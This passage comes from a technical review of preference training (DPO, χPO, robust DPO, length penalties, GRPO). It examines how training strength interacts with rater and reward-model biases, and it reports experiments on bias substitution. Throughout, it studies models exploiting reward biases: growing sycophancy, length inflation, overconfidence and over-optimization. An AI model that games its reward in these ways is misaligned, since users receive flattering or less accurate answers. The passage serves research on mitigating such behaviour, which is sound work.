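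That loss can be large. In the earlier example, a model starts out agreeing with false beliefs 30% of the time, and agreeing earns 0.5 points more reward than not agreeing. Suppose that on other questions it answers correctly 30% of the time, and correct answers earn 1 point more than wrong ones. The table applies the usual tilt formula to both cases.

| Training | Agrees with false beliefs | Answers other questions correctly |
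|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Tilt 1 | 41% | 54% |
| Tilt 2 | 54% | 76% |
| Tilt 4 | 76% | 96% |
| Tilt 4, bias removed | 30% | 96% |

Reducing the tilt from 4 to 2 lowers agreement with false beliefs by 22 points, but it also lowers accuracy on the other questions by 20 points. The model still agrees with false beliefs much more often than it did before training. Removing the bias from the reward avoids this increase without reducing accuracy.

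Bias estimates are uncertain, which weakens the case for calculating a precise setting from them. Estimates of raters' preference for agreement differ widely between datasets, and a reward model can even be biased in the opposite direction from its raters. But this uncertainty doesn't justify leaving the settings alone, because the existing β also reflects a judgment about how far to trust the reward. If a team can identify the bias and check a correction, it should correct the bias first and then retest several training strengths. If it can't, somewhat weaker training is a reasonable temporary protection, as long as the team can accept losing some useful learning.

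### Noise, scarce data and shared bias

Label noise alone is a poor reason to raise β, because noise shrinks reward gaps, which already acts like a larger β. If 25% of labels flip at random, a reward gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.47.

Noise makes each label less informative. When raters choose two answers almost equally often and 25% of labels are flipped, a team needs about four times as many labels to estimate the preference equally well. The best responses are to collect more labels, have several people judge the same pair, or drop uncertain judgments, as Ye and colleagues did. With too few labels, the reward model will also make errors that optimization can exploit. In an earlier simulation that Jinnai and colleagues cite, best-of-N began to get worse beyond N = 16 when 25% of labels were wrong.

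Scarce data is a better reason for weaker training, because a reward model trained on too few answers can't score unfamiliar ones reliably. Jinnai and colleagues found that best-of-N got worse beyond N = 32 when they limited the proxy reward model's training data. The adjustment can be small. Under the rule that the KL budget should grow as the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quarter as many comparisons lowers the budget by only 1.4 nats. As the team collects more labels, it can test whether a smaller β has become safe.

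More labels won't fix a bias that raters share, so the team should first try to correct it in the labels, the reward or the loss. Any reduction in training strength should then depend on the remaining bias, the uncertainty in its estimate and the likely size of unmeasured biases. If the team can't correct the bias, a larger β makes most sense when small shifts are tolerable and large ones do serious harm. The evaluator used to compare settings must not share the raters' bias, or it may favor training that is too strong, as AlpacaEval 2 did in the experiments by Ivison and colleagues.

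## Do bias-corrected objectives allow stronger training?

In theory, the more of a bias a correction removes, the harder a team can train. A reward gap of g in favor of some feature multiplies the odds of that feature by exp(g/β). If a correction removes 80% of the gap, the team can divide β by five and get the same shift in odds. In practice, the correction may rely on a poor estimate or target the wrong kind of error, and other errors may limit training before this bias does.

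Testing whether a bias-corrected objective allows stronger training requires runs at several training strengths, with and without the correction. Some corrections keep the model good over a wider range of strengths. Others raise peak quality or shift the strength at which it occurs, but quality still falls soon after the peak. Most published comparisons use one tuned setting per method, so they can't distinguish these two effects.

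### Random label flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance reverses each label with probability ε, the flip rate. Let L be the DPO loss for a pair with its label as recorded, and L′ the loss with the label reversed. They compare two corrections, both of which need only an estimate of ε:

label-smoothed DPO: (1 − ε)L + εL′

robust DPO: [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

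These are the cDPO and rDPO that Ye and colleagues tested. To see why robust DPO works, let C be the loss under the correct label and W the loss under the wrong one. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε, so the numerator averages

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)C − εW] + ε[(1 − ε)W − εC] = [(1 − ε)² − ε²]C = (1 − 2ε)C

The subtraction cancels the W terms, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves C, the loss that perfect labels would give on average. The division only restores the scale, and Chowdhury and colleagues note that it does not change which model minimizes the loss.

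For example, suppose 90% of raters prefer the better answer and 20% of labels then flip at random.

| Loss | Preference the model fits | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on perfect labels | 90% | 2.20 |
| DPO on flipped labels | 74% | 1.05 |
| Label-smoothed DPO | 64% | 0.59 |
| Robust DPO | 90% | 2.20 |

Label smoothing weakens training by shrinking the reward gap further, much as a larger β would. Robust DPO restores the gap, which strengthens training on the same labels.

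The gradients differ in the same way. If DPO gives a pair the weight w, label smoothing gives it w − ε and robust DPO gives it w + ε/(1 − 2ε). The smoothed weight reaches zero once the model predicts the recorded label with probability 1 − ε, so training on that pair stops. Robust DPO's weight never reaches zero, so the method relies on the updates from correct and wrong labels to balance each other. Chowdhury and colleagues' theory implies that this takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO would need without flips, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

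They tested the losses by training GPT-2 Large to continue movie reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they flipped 40% of 10,000 training labels. The table gives the average true reward during training.

| Steps | DPO, no flips | DPO | Label-smoothed DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
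| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Robust DPO kept the top score throughout, so it widened the usable range of step counts. But the task was easy, since DPO with clean labels reached the same score within 200 steps. The researchers also knew the exact flip rate.

The flip rate in Anthropic's human preference data is unknown, so robust DPO was run with assumed rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 worked best. For Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for label smoothing. Robust DPO also trains the model more strongly, so ordinary DPO with a smaller β might have closed some of that gap.

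Later methods estimate which labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) assigns each pair a probability of being correctly labeled, reversed or tied, and did best among the methods it compared when 5% to 30% of labels were flipped. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) suggests checking the data first, because its theory predicts that ordinary training is most sensitive to flipped labels when preferred and rejected answers are poorly separated.

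### Why a flip rate cannot correct a rater bias

Robust DPO makes a rater bias worse. It fits the preference

(observed preference − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

which is further from 50% than the observed one. Suppose raters choose the flattering answer 60% of the time when two answers are equally good. With ε = 0.1, robust DPO fits 62.5%, and the reward gap for flattery grows from 0.41 to 0.51. With ε = 0.2, it fits 67%, and the gap grows to 0.69.

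Correcting an error that follows a feature takes two flip rates. Let u be how often raters wrongly choose the flattering answer when the other is better, and v how often they make the opposite mistake. The true preference for the flattering answer is then

(observed preference − u) / (1 − u − v)

With u = 0.2 and v = 0, the correction changes an observed 60% to the correct 50%. But estimating u and v requires knowing which answers were better, and that can't be determined from preference data alone.

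*PORT* (2026), which reweights individual tokens in the loss, comes closer to testing systematic errors. It compared uniform 40% label flips with flips whose probability depended on the reward difference between the answers, and its method beat the strongest alternative by about 4% in win rate under both. The reward-dependent flips don't favor length or flattery, so the result doesn't show that the method can handle a rater bias.

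### Subtracting a preference for length

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract a charge of α per token from the reward. The KL-penalized solution then becomes

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp([r(y) − αn(y)]/β) / Z

where n(y) is the number of tokens. Solving for r(y) and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the length-regularized DPO loss:

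loss = −log σ( β log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)] + α(n₁ − n₂) )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. When the chosen answer is longer, the last term already accounts for part of the preference, so the model learns less from that pair, and it learns more when the chosen answer is shorter.

This loss requires an estimate of α, the raters' bias per token in log-odds. α doesn't depend on β, so a team can change the training strength without estimating α again. *PRISM-X* found on one measure that 100 more characters multiplied the odds of preference by 1.15. If 100 characters are about 25 tokens and all of that preference is bias, α is about 0.006. Park and colleagues used 0.005 and 0.01 for dialogue.

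In the study's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, but DPO roughly doubled the length of a 2.8-billion-parameter model's answers, and smaller values of β made them longer still. Models trained with length regularization at smaller β produced answers of the same average length as ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, but with win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. These models also moved further from the reference model. The correction therefore allowed stronger training for a team that wants to keep answers short.

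At the same β, the correction raised the win rate slightly on dialogue and lowered it slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 judged the answers and tends to favor long ones, so these comparisons may understate the correction's benefit.

Rafailov and colleagues then tested the same correction on summaries over a wider range of KL divergences. It changed the best win rate available at each divergence but did not stop over-optimization, and may have made it worse. At low divergence, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one, although it won more often after adjustment for length. Over-optimization presumably persisted because length is only one of the features that training can exploit.

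They also measured how much of a model's learned DPO reward could be predicted from answer length alone. Length predicted more of it in smaller models and in models trained under a smaller KL budget. They argue that a model relies on simple features when it has little capacity or little room to move away from the reference model. Weaker training may therefore produce shorter answers while making length a larger part of what the model has learned.

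### Normalizing for length

Like the length-normalized DPO used for Olmo 3, SimPO averages over tokens, but it also requires the chosen answer to lead by a margin γ:

loss = −log σ( (β/n₁) log p(chosen) − (β/n₂) log p(rejected) − γ )

Without a reference model, SimPO has no KL penalty, and its β only sets the scale of the scores.

Neither loss uses an estimate of rater bias. Normalization stops an answer from getting a larger score just because the score sums over more tokens, but it does not remove the raters' preference for length. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, length-normalized DPO still fits a 60% preference for the longer one.

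*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) collects AlpacaEval 2 results for several of these losses. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Loss | Llama 3 8B, length-controlled | Llama 3 8B, raw | Mistral 7B, length-controlled | Mistral 7B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 26.8% | 24.9% |
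| Length-regularized DPO | 41.1% | 37.8% | 27.3% | 24.5% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 40.5% | 32.1% | 34.8% |

SimPO scored highest of the three, but on Mistral its raw win rate exceeded its length-controlled one, suggesting its answers were still long. Each figure comes from one tuned setting, so the table shows higher peak scores but not how wide the range of usable settings is. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a modified DPO loss improved performance while making answers 10% to 40% shorter, but this result has the same limitation.

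Teams that train a separate reward model can make the correction there. ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Their sum has to predict the raters' choices, and the training loss adds a penalty proportional to

|correlation of the quality score with length| − correlation of the length score with length

The team then discards the length score and trains on the quality score alone. This needs no numerical estimate of the bias, but it assumes that quality is unrelated to length. If complete answers tend to be longer, forcing the correlation between the quality score and length to zero also removes some credit for completeness.

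### A penalty that keeps agreement from rising

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops preference training from increasing agreement with a false belief. Among all models that agree no more often than the reference model, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would produce. Training on a corrected reward gives exactly that model:

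corrected reward = r(y) − λ, if the answer agrees with the false belief

corrected reward = r(y), otherwise

The penalty λ divides the weight of every agreeing answer by exp(λ/β). With M₁ and M₀ again the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, setting M₁/exp(λ/β) equal to M₀ gives

λ = β log(M₁/M₀), or zero if M₁ is smaller than M₀

If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher, M₁/M₀ is exp(0.5/β), so λ is 0.5 at every training strength. A team can then estimate the bias once and choose β freely.

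When scores vary within each group, the right penalty changes with the tilt. The last two columns of the table use the earlier examples, in which 1% of the answers in one group score 3 and the rest score 0, while every answer in the other group scores 1.

| Tilt | Agreeing answers all score 0.5 higher | A few excellent corrections | A few excellent agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0 |
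| 2 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.85 |

In the last column, a team that calibrated its penalty at a tilt of 1 or 2 would conclude that it needed no penalty, leaving it unprotected at a tilt of 4. A team that changes β should therefore recalculate the penalty.

Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not generalize to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising across all prompts with a false belief. Agreement could still rise on some of those prompts.

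The correction also needs a detector that identifies, during training, whether an answer agrees with the user, and a way to determine whether the user is wrong. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and an answer can endorse a belief by mentioning some facts and not others. The model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

Even a fixed error rate matters more as training gets stronger. Suppose the reference model agrees 30% of the time and agreeing answers score 0.5 higher. The table compares a penalty that is 20% too small with a correctly sized penalty whose detector misses 20% of agreeing answers. A perfect correction would keep agreement at 30%.

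| Tilt | No correction | Penalty 20% too small | Detector misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 32% | 33% |
| 4 | 76% | 39% | 49% |
| 10 | 98% | 54% | 93% |

At a tilt of 10, the faulty detector gives almost no protection, because training concentrates on the agreeing answers that escape the penalty. A slightly wrong penalty does much less damage than a detector that consistently misses some of these answers.

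Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their penalty. They cite a study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. That result supports the general approach, but nobody has shown how much useful learning the minimal penalty preserves or how far it would let a team lower β.

### Caution about uncertain rewards

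Another family of corrections targets the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add half the χ² divergence to the usual KL penalty. Their method, χPO, changes one part of the DPO loss. With w(y) = p(y)/p₀(y), it replaces log w(y) with w(y) + log w(y):

loss = −log σ( β[w(chosen) + log w(chosen)] − β[w(rejected) + log w(rejected)] )

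They also limit how large the difference inside σ can get. The added χ² term strongly discourages large increases in an answer's probability. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the KL penalty at β = 0.1 allows training to multiply an answer's probability by up to 22,000. Adding the χ² term lowers that limit to roughly 11.

One of their examples shows why this helps. A safe answer has a probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two rare answers each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of labeled pairs. One has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, but the labels may well include neither, so the reward model can easily confuse them. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.03, a model trained with the KL penalty would give the zero-reward answer almost every time, while a model trained with χPO would give it less than 1% of the time.

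To test the method, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. The table shows average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
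| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

This is the clearest case of a wider usable range. The best scores of χPO and DPO are almost equal, but χPO still works at a β where DPO fails completely. χPO does not remove over-optimization, since its win rate also fell after four passes at β = 0.05. Part of its advantage comes from gentler training, because it stays much closer to the reference model than DPO does at the same β. The result is therefore stronger evidence that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β than that moving further from the reference model helps.

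The estimate χPO needs is the reward model's statistical error, which shrinks as a team collects labels. Up to constants, Huang and colleagues bound the model's shortfall by

√(C × e²) + βC + e²/β

where e² is the average squared error in reward differences and C measures how well the data cover the answers of the model chosen for comparison. The last two terms balance at β = e/√C. Since e² falls in proportion to the number of labels, four times as many labels would justify half the β.

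But e² measures the distance from the reward that best describes the raters' preferences, including any preference for flattery. With unlimited labels, e² and the recommended β would both approach zero, and the model would maximize the biased reward. The table shows how the χ² term affects a known bias at β = 0.1, assuming agreeing answers score 0.5 higher.

| Agreement before training | After training, KL penalty | After training, χPO |
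|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 4% |
| 30% | 98% | 83% |

χPO gives strong protection when the biased behavior is rare and little when it is common. It limits rare correct answers just as much.

Ensembles of reward models apply the same caution in a different way. A team trains several reward models with different random seeds or different samples of the data, and then uses

cautious reward = average score − k × standard deviation of the scores

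where k sets the degree of caution. The models tend to disagree about unfamiliar answers, so those answers lose reward. If every model learned from the same raters, though, all of them will give flattery about the same bonus. The standard deviation will be small, and the bonus will survive. An ensemble could expose the bias only if its members learned from groups of raters with different biases.

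### Changing β during training

Some methods adjust β from pair to pair or batch to batch. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, found that the best β depends on how different the paired answers are. When the answers were similar in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. When a small model had written the rejected answers, which made the gap larger, a higher β helped. Their method sets β for each batch:

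β = β₀ × [1 + k(M − M₀)]

β₀ is the usual value, k is a constant between 0 and 1, M is the batch's average reward difference between chosen and rejected answers according to the model being trained, and M₀ is a running average of M. The method also leaves out 20% of the pairs, mostly those with unusual reward differences. The table shows win rates for different mixtures of the two kinds of pair.

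| Share of pairs with a large gap | DPO | β set for each pair | β set for each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 57.7% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 16.8% | 34.9% |

Setting β for each batch helped with both mixtures, but the win rate still dropped sharply as the share of large-gap pairs grew. Setting it for each pair made results worse, which Wu and colleagues attribute to outliers receiving extreme values of β.

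Lee and colleagues succeeded in setting β separately for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the model would rank the two answers if β were slightly smaller or larger, then moves β in whichever direction separates the chosen answer more clearly from the rejected one. On Llama 3 8B, it raised the length-controlled win rate to 46.4%, above every loss in the earlier table. When they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data with β at 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's.

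ε-DPO tends to raise β for pairs with small reward differences, while β-DPO raises it for batches with large ones. Opposite rules can both beat a fixed β because β does two jobs in the DPO loss. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that it sets the strength of the penalty and also multiplies the gradient. Raising β for a pair can therefore make the model learn more from it, at least early in training.

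A smaller β does not always move the model further, which complicates any test that sweeps β. Kruzhilov found that, at a fixed learning rate, the model hardly moves when β is very small, moves furthest at an intermediate value, and moves less again when β is large. Runs with nearly identical loss curves could differ several-fold in KL divergence. A correction that seems to tolerate a tiny β may not have trained the model much, so a fair comparison plots quality against measured KL divergence rather than β.

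Neither adaptive method uses an estimate of rater bias. Both rely on the trained model's own ranking of the answers, which already includes any bias the model has learned from the labels.

### Which corrections widen the usable range?

χPO has the best evidence of a wider range, followed by robust DPO when label errors are truly random. Both address errors that more data would also reduce. Length regularization is the best-tested correction for a rater bias, and it allows stronger training if the limit is answer length. It does not prevent the later decline in overall quality. For SimPO and ε-DPO, the evidence mainly shows a higher peak, and β-DPO's gains come from tests that varied the data more than the training strength.

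The agreement penalty has the strongest theoretical case for allowing stronger training without more sycophancy, because an exact correction would work at any training strength, but it also has the least evidence. A useful experiment would train models with and without the penalty at several values of β and measure the KL divergence each run reached. It would then use questions with known answers to test how often each model agrees with false beliefs and how accurate it is on other questions.

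A team may need separate corrections for bias and estimation error. A length or agreement penalty does not fix the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar answers, and neither χPO nor an ensemble corrects for preferences that raters share.

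## Does correcting one bias push the model toward another?

Correcting one bias can make another worse when the two features are related. Max Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, they report an experiment in which a length penalty shortened a model's answers but also made the model more confident and less accurate. They also prove that the usual tests of a correction can miss the problem.

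### How removing one reward changes other features

A team usually estimates a correction on a fixed set of answers, such as a preference dataset. Training then moves the model toward different answers, where the corrected feature may relate differently to other features.

For example, suppose the reward is length + confidence + quality. Each feature is normally distributed across the reference model's answers, with a standard deviation of 1. Quality is unrelated to the other two features, but length and confidence have a −0.5 correlation because hedging makes answers longer. The table shows how far training at a tilt of 1 shifts each feature's average.

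| Feature | Original reward | Length removed from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Confidence | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Quality | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Removing the reward for length doubles the shift in confidence, even though the reward for confidence is unchanged. The length reward had been limiting confidence, because longer answers hedged more. Without it, answers also become shorter than the reference model's, because training favors confident answers, which tend to be short.

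The estimate of the bias can also be wrong for the new answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that reward rises with length up to roughly 100 tokens and then levels off, so a per-token penalty that suits short answers would be too large for long ones. In a simulation with a curved reward, they estimated the same bias on two sets of answers whose averages on the biased feature differed by 1.5 standard deviations. The two estimates had opposite signs, and one of the resulting corrections raised true quality while the other lowered it.

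### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

In the main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using a β of 0.02 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the answers, and they subtracted a length penalty of λ points for every 100 tokens. They trained four models at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8.

They then asked each model 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that each answer was right. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and measured how often each one abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

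| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed close to their starting values without a penalty, so the penalty caused the damage. At λ = 8, stated confidence also became less predictive of which answers were right. The problem did not show up in MMLU scores. The penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy.

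The model became more overconfident mainly because it got more answers wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of the 19-point increase. The loss of accuracy is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, while the reward model gave higher scores to confident answers. They did not test whether the reward for confidence drove the change, and they used only one reward model, one starting model and one set of training prompts.

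The larger penalty, λ = 8, also did much more than offset the bias toward length. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, but this penalty made them 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. It subtracted 0.08 points per token, compared with at most 0.01 in the dialogue experiments by Park and colleagues, although the reward scales may differ. At λ = 4, answers stayed close to their original length and the signs of overconfidence were of borderline statistical significance. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the danger of a heavy penalty than about the effects of a correction that matches the measured bias.

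### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a model trained with it to one trained without it. They look at true quality and at the biased features that the correction does not target.

| Change in true quality | Other biased features stay the same | Another biased feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
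| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the λ = 8 runs as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of true quality.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too large or because the feature it targets carried useful information. A team can tell which by applying only part of the correction. If some fraction improves on the uncorrected model, the full correction was too large. If none does, the correction is removing useful information.

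### Why a fixed test set can miss the difference

Developers often judge a correction by how well the corrected reward model ranks a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can always distinguish success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection, even if the test set includes the true quality of every answer.

Their proof uses the same reward, correction, test answers and β in four cases, but a different reference model in each. Every test score is therefore identical, while the trained models differ. The reward is again length + confidence + quality, and the correction removes length. This changes the average of each remaining feature by

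−(its correlation with length in the reference model's answers) × tilt

The table gives the four cases at a tilt of 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
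| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the substitution case, confidence falls, so the model has not swapped one bias for another in the ordinary sense, but the definition counts a change in either direction. The proof does not depend on confidence falling, because changing the correlation between length and confidence to −0.5 would make confidence rise by 0.5 without affecting any test score.

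The proof requires test answers that differ from the reference model's own. If the test set is a sample of the reference model's answers, a team that knows β can weight each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate how the trained model will behave. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the reference model rarely gives. If training raises an answer's probability from 1 in 10,000 to one half, a sample of 1,000 reference answers will miss it about 90% of the time.

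The proof also doesn't show how often test scores mislead, only that they can. Lamparth and colleagues cite figures from *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, in which the rank correlation between a reward model's test accuracy and the resulting model's performance was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. A fixed test set can therefore help a team reject poor reward models, but it can't confirm that a correction worked.

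### What testing the trained model adds

A team can tell the outcomes apart by measuring quality and the other biased features in the two trained models' answers. Lamparth and colleagues also prove this, though it follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two reference models.

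The team needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of features that might change. A feature missing from the list could still get worse, and comparing averages can miss changes that cancel out. A long list also produces false alarms. If a team checks 10 independent features at the 5% significance level, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one change that isn't real.

### Retests of two length corrections

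Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) fits a smooth curve to reward as a function of length and subtracts that curve from the reward. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) instead finds a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones, and removes it.

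A 1-billion-parameter model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models picked the best. When answers to all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

The table shows this same-prompt correlation for each reward model, and the length-adjusted win rate of the answer chosen after a correction against the one chosen before it. A win rate of 50% means no change.

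| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
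| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration turned a preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models. On mathematics problems, every reward model favored longer answers after calibration. The Allen Institute model already slightly preferred shorter answers on the AlpacaEval prompts, and both corrections made its choices worse. Calibration also lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems from 71.5% to 67.9%.

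These results show that a correction can look successful on pooled data and still leave a bias that affects which answers are selected. They don't show whether the correction pushed the model toward another bias, because the researchers did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers. Lamparth and Fein helped develop the method that did better, and they ran calibration without tuning its default setting.

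*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* itself reports better results, with an average gain of 3.11 points across 33 reward models on a ranking benchmark and higher length-controlled win rates after training. Lamparth and colleagues put the gains after DPO at about 7 to 9.5 points, much larger than the losses in their best-of-64 test.

### Are shorter answers more sycophantic?

To see whether a length correction might affect sycophancy, Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After they controlled for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not. A penalty on length could therefore favor endorsement.

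The link between sycophancy and answer length depends on how sycophancy is measured. The result above came from a language model judging whether each answer endorsed the author. When the eight models instead gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the author was at fault, sycophantic verdicts had no reliable link to answer length. The direction of the link also varies between studies. *The Granularity Gap* found that longer answers from Gemini models were slightly more sycophantic. A team therefore has to measure the relationship in its own model's answers.

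### The survey of 30 methods

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to show that its method reduced bias without side effects.

| Evidence on the quality of trained or selected answers | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the work did not report enough about other biased features | 12 |
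| The work did not isolate the correction's effect on quality | 13 |

Two of the five works with a drop in quality are the corrections that the researchers retested. A third is the length-regularized DPO of Park and colleagues, which lowered the win rate on summaries from about 56% to about 45% at a β of 0.05. Park and colleagues called the change statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Neither analysis accounts for differences between training runs, because each setting had only one.

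A method can improve a model substantially and still fall short of this standard, which requires evidence that every other biased feature on a stated list stayed the same. The survey therefore doesn't show that the other methods failed. The 12 works in the middle row give a team some reason to try those methods, but no reason to assume they have no side effects.

### Evidence from other researchers

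Some evidence from other groups also points to substitution. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues, who trained three models with a similar length penalty. The models' win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusals. Miao and colleagues did not compare these refusals with those of a model trained without the penalty.

In another study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers reweighted preference data to make a reward model less sensitive to style. The reward model's accuracy on one set of easy safety questions fell by 44 points. The reweighting reduced the influence of pairs that favored a long, helpful answer over a short refusal. The researchers did not train a language model with this reward, so the effect on a language model's answers is unknown.

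Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida report in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* that existing corrections to trained reward models usually target only length and involve performance trade-offs. They propose suppressing signals for several biases at once.

Li et al. (2026), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, report that their method reduced biases toward length, sycophancy and format and improved performance after RLHF. Lamparth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because it doesn't separate the effect of removing bias from other improvements. Even so, the result counts against the idea that correcting a bias must make the model worse in some other way.

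### Why β and the step count need retuning

Correcting one bias can strengthen another if the training method divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, which are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. Removing length reduces the reward's standard deviation from 1.73 to 1.41. Dividing by the smaller number gives confidence and quality 22% more weight, so the team would need to raise β by 22% to keep the model's tilt toward them the same.

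Correlations between features can reverse this effect. In an example from Lamparth and colleagues, removing a bias increases the standard deviation of the reward from 1.12 to 1.41, so the team would need to lower β by about 21%. If the training method doesn't rescale rewards, subtracting the bias leaves the weights on the other features unchanged, so β needs no adjustment for scale.

The correction can also change which bias limits training. In the opening example, removing the reward for length doubled the shift in confidence. If excessive confidence is the main concern, the team would have to double β to restore the original shift, which would halve the gain in quality. If length and confidence were correlated at +0.5, the same correction would reduce the shift in confidence from 1.5 to 1, and the team could train 1.5 times as hard.

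The number of training steps needs retesting too, because a stopping point early enough to keep answers from getting too long may be too late to prevent overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues used the same β and step count for all three penalties, so their experiment doesn't show whether weaker training would have prevented the loss of accuracy. After adding a correction, a team should compare several values of β and several checkpoints, and repeat the comparison if it changes the reference model.

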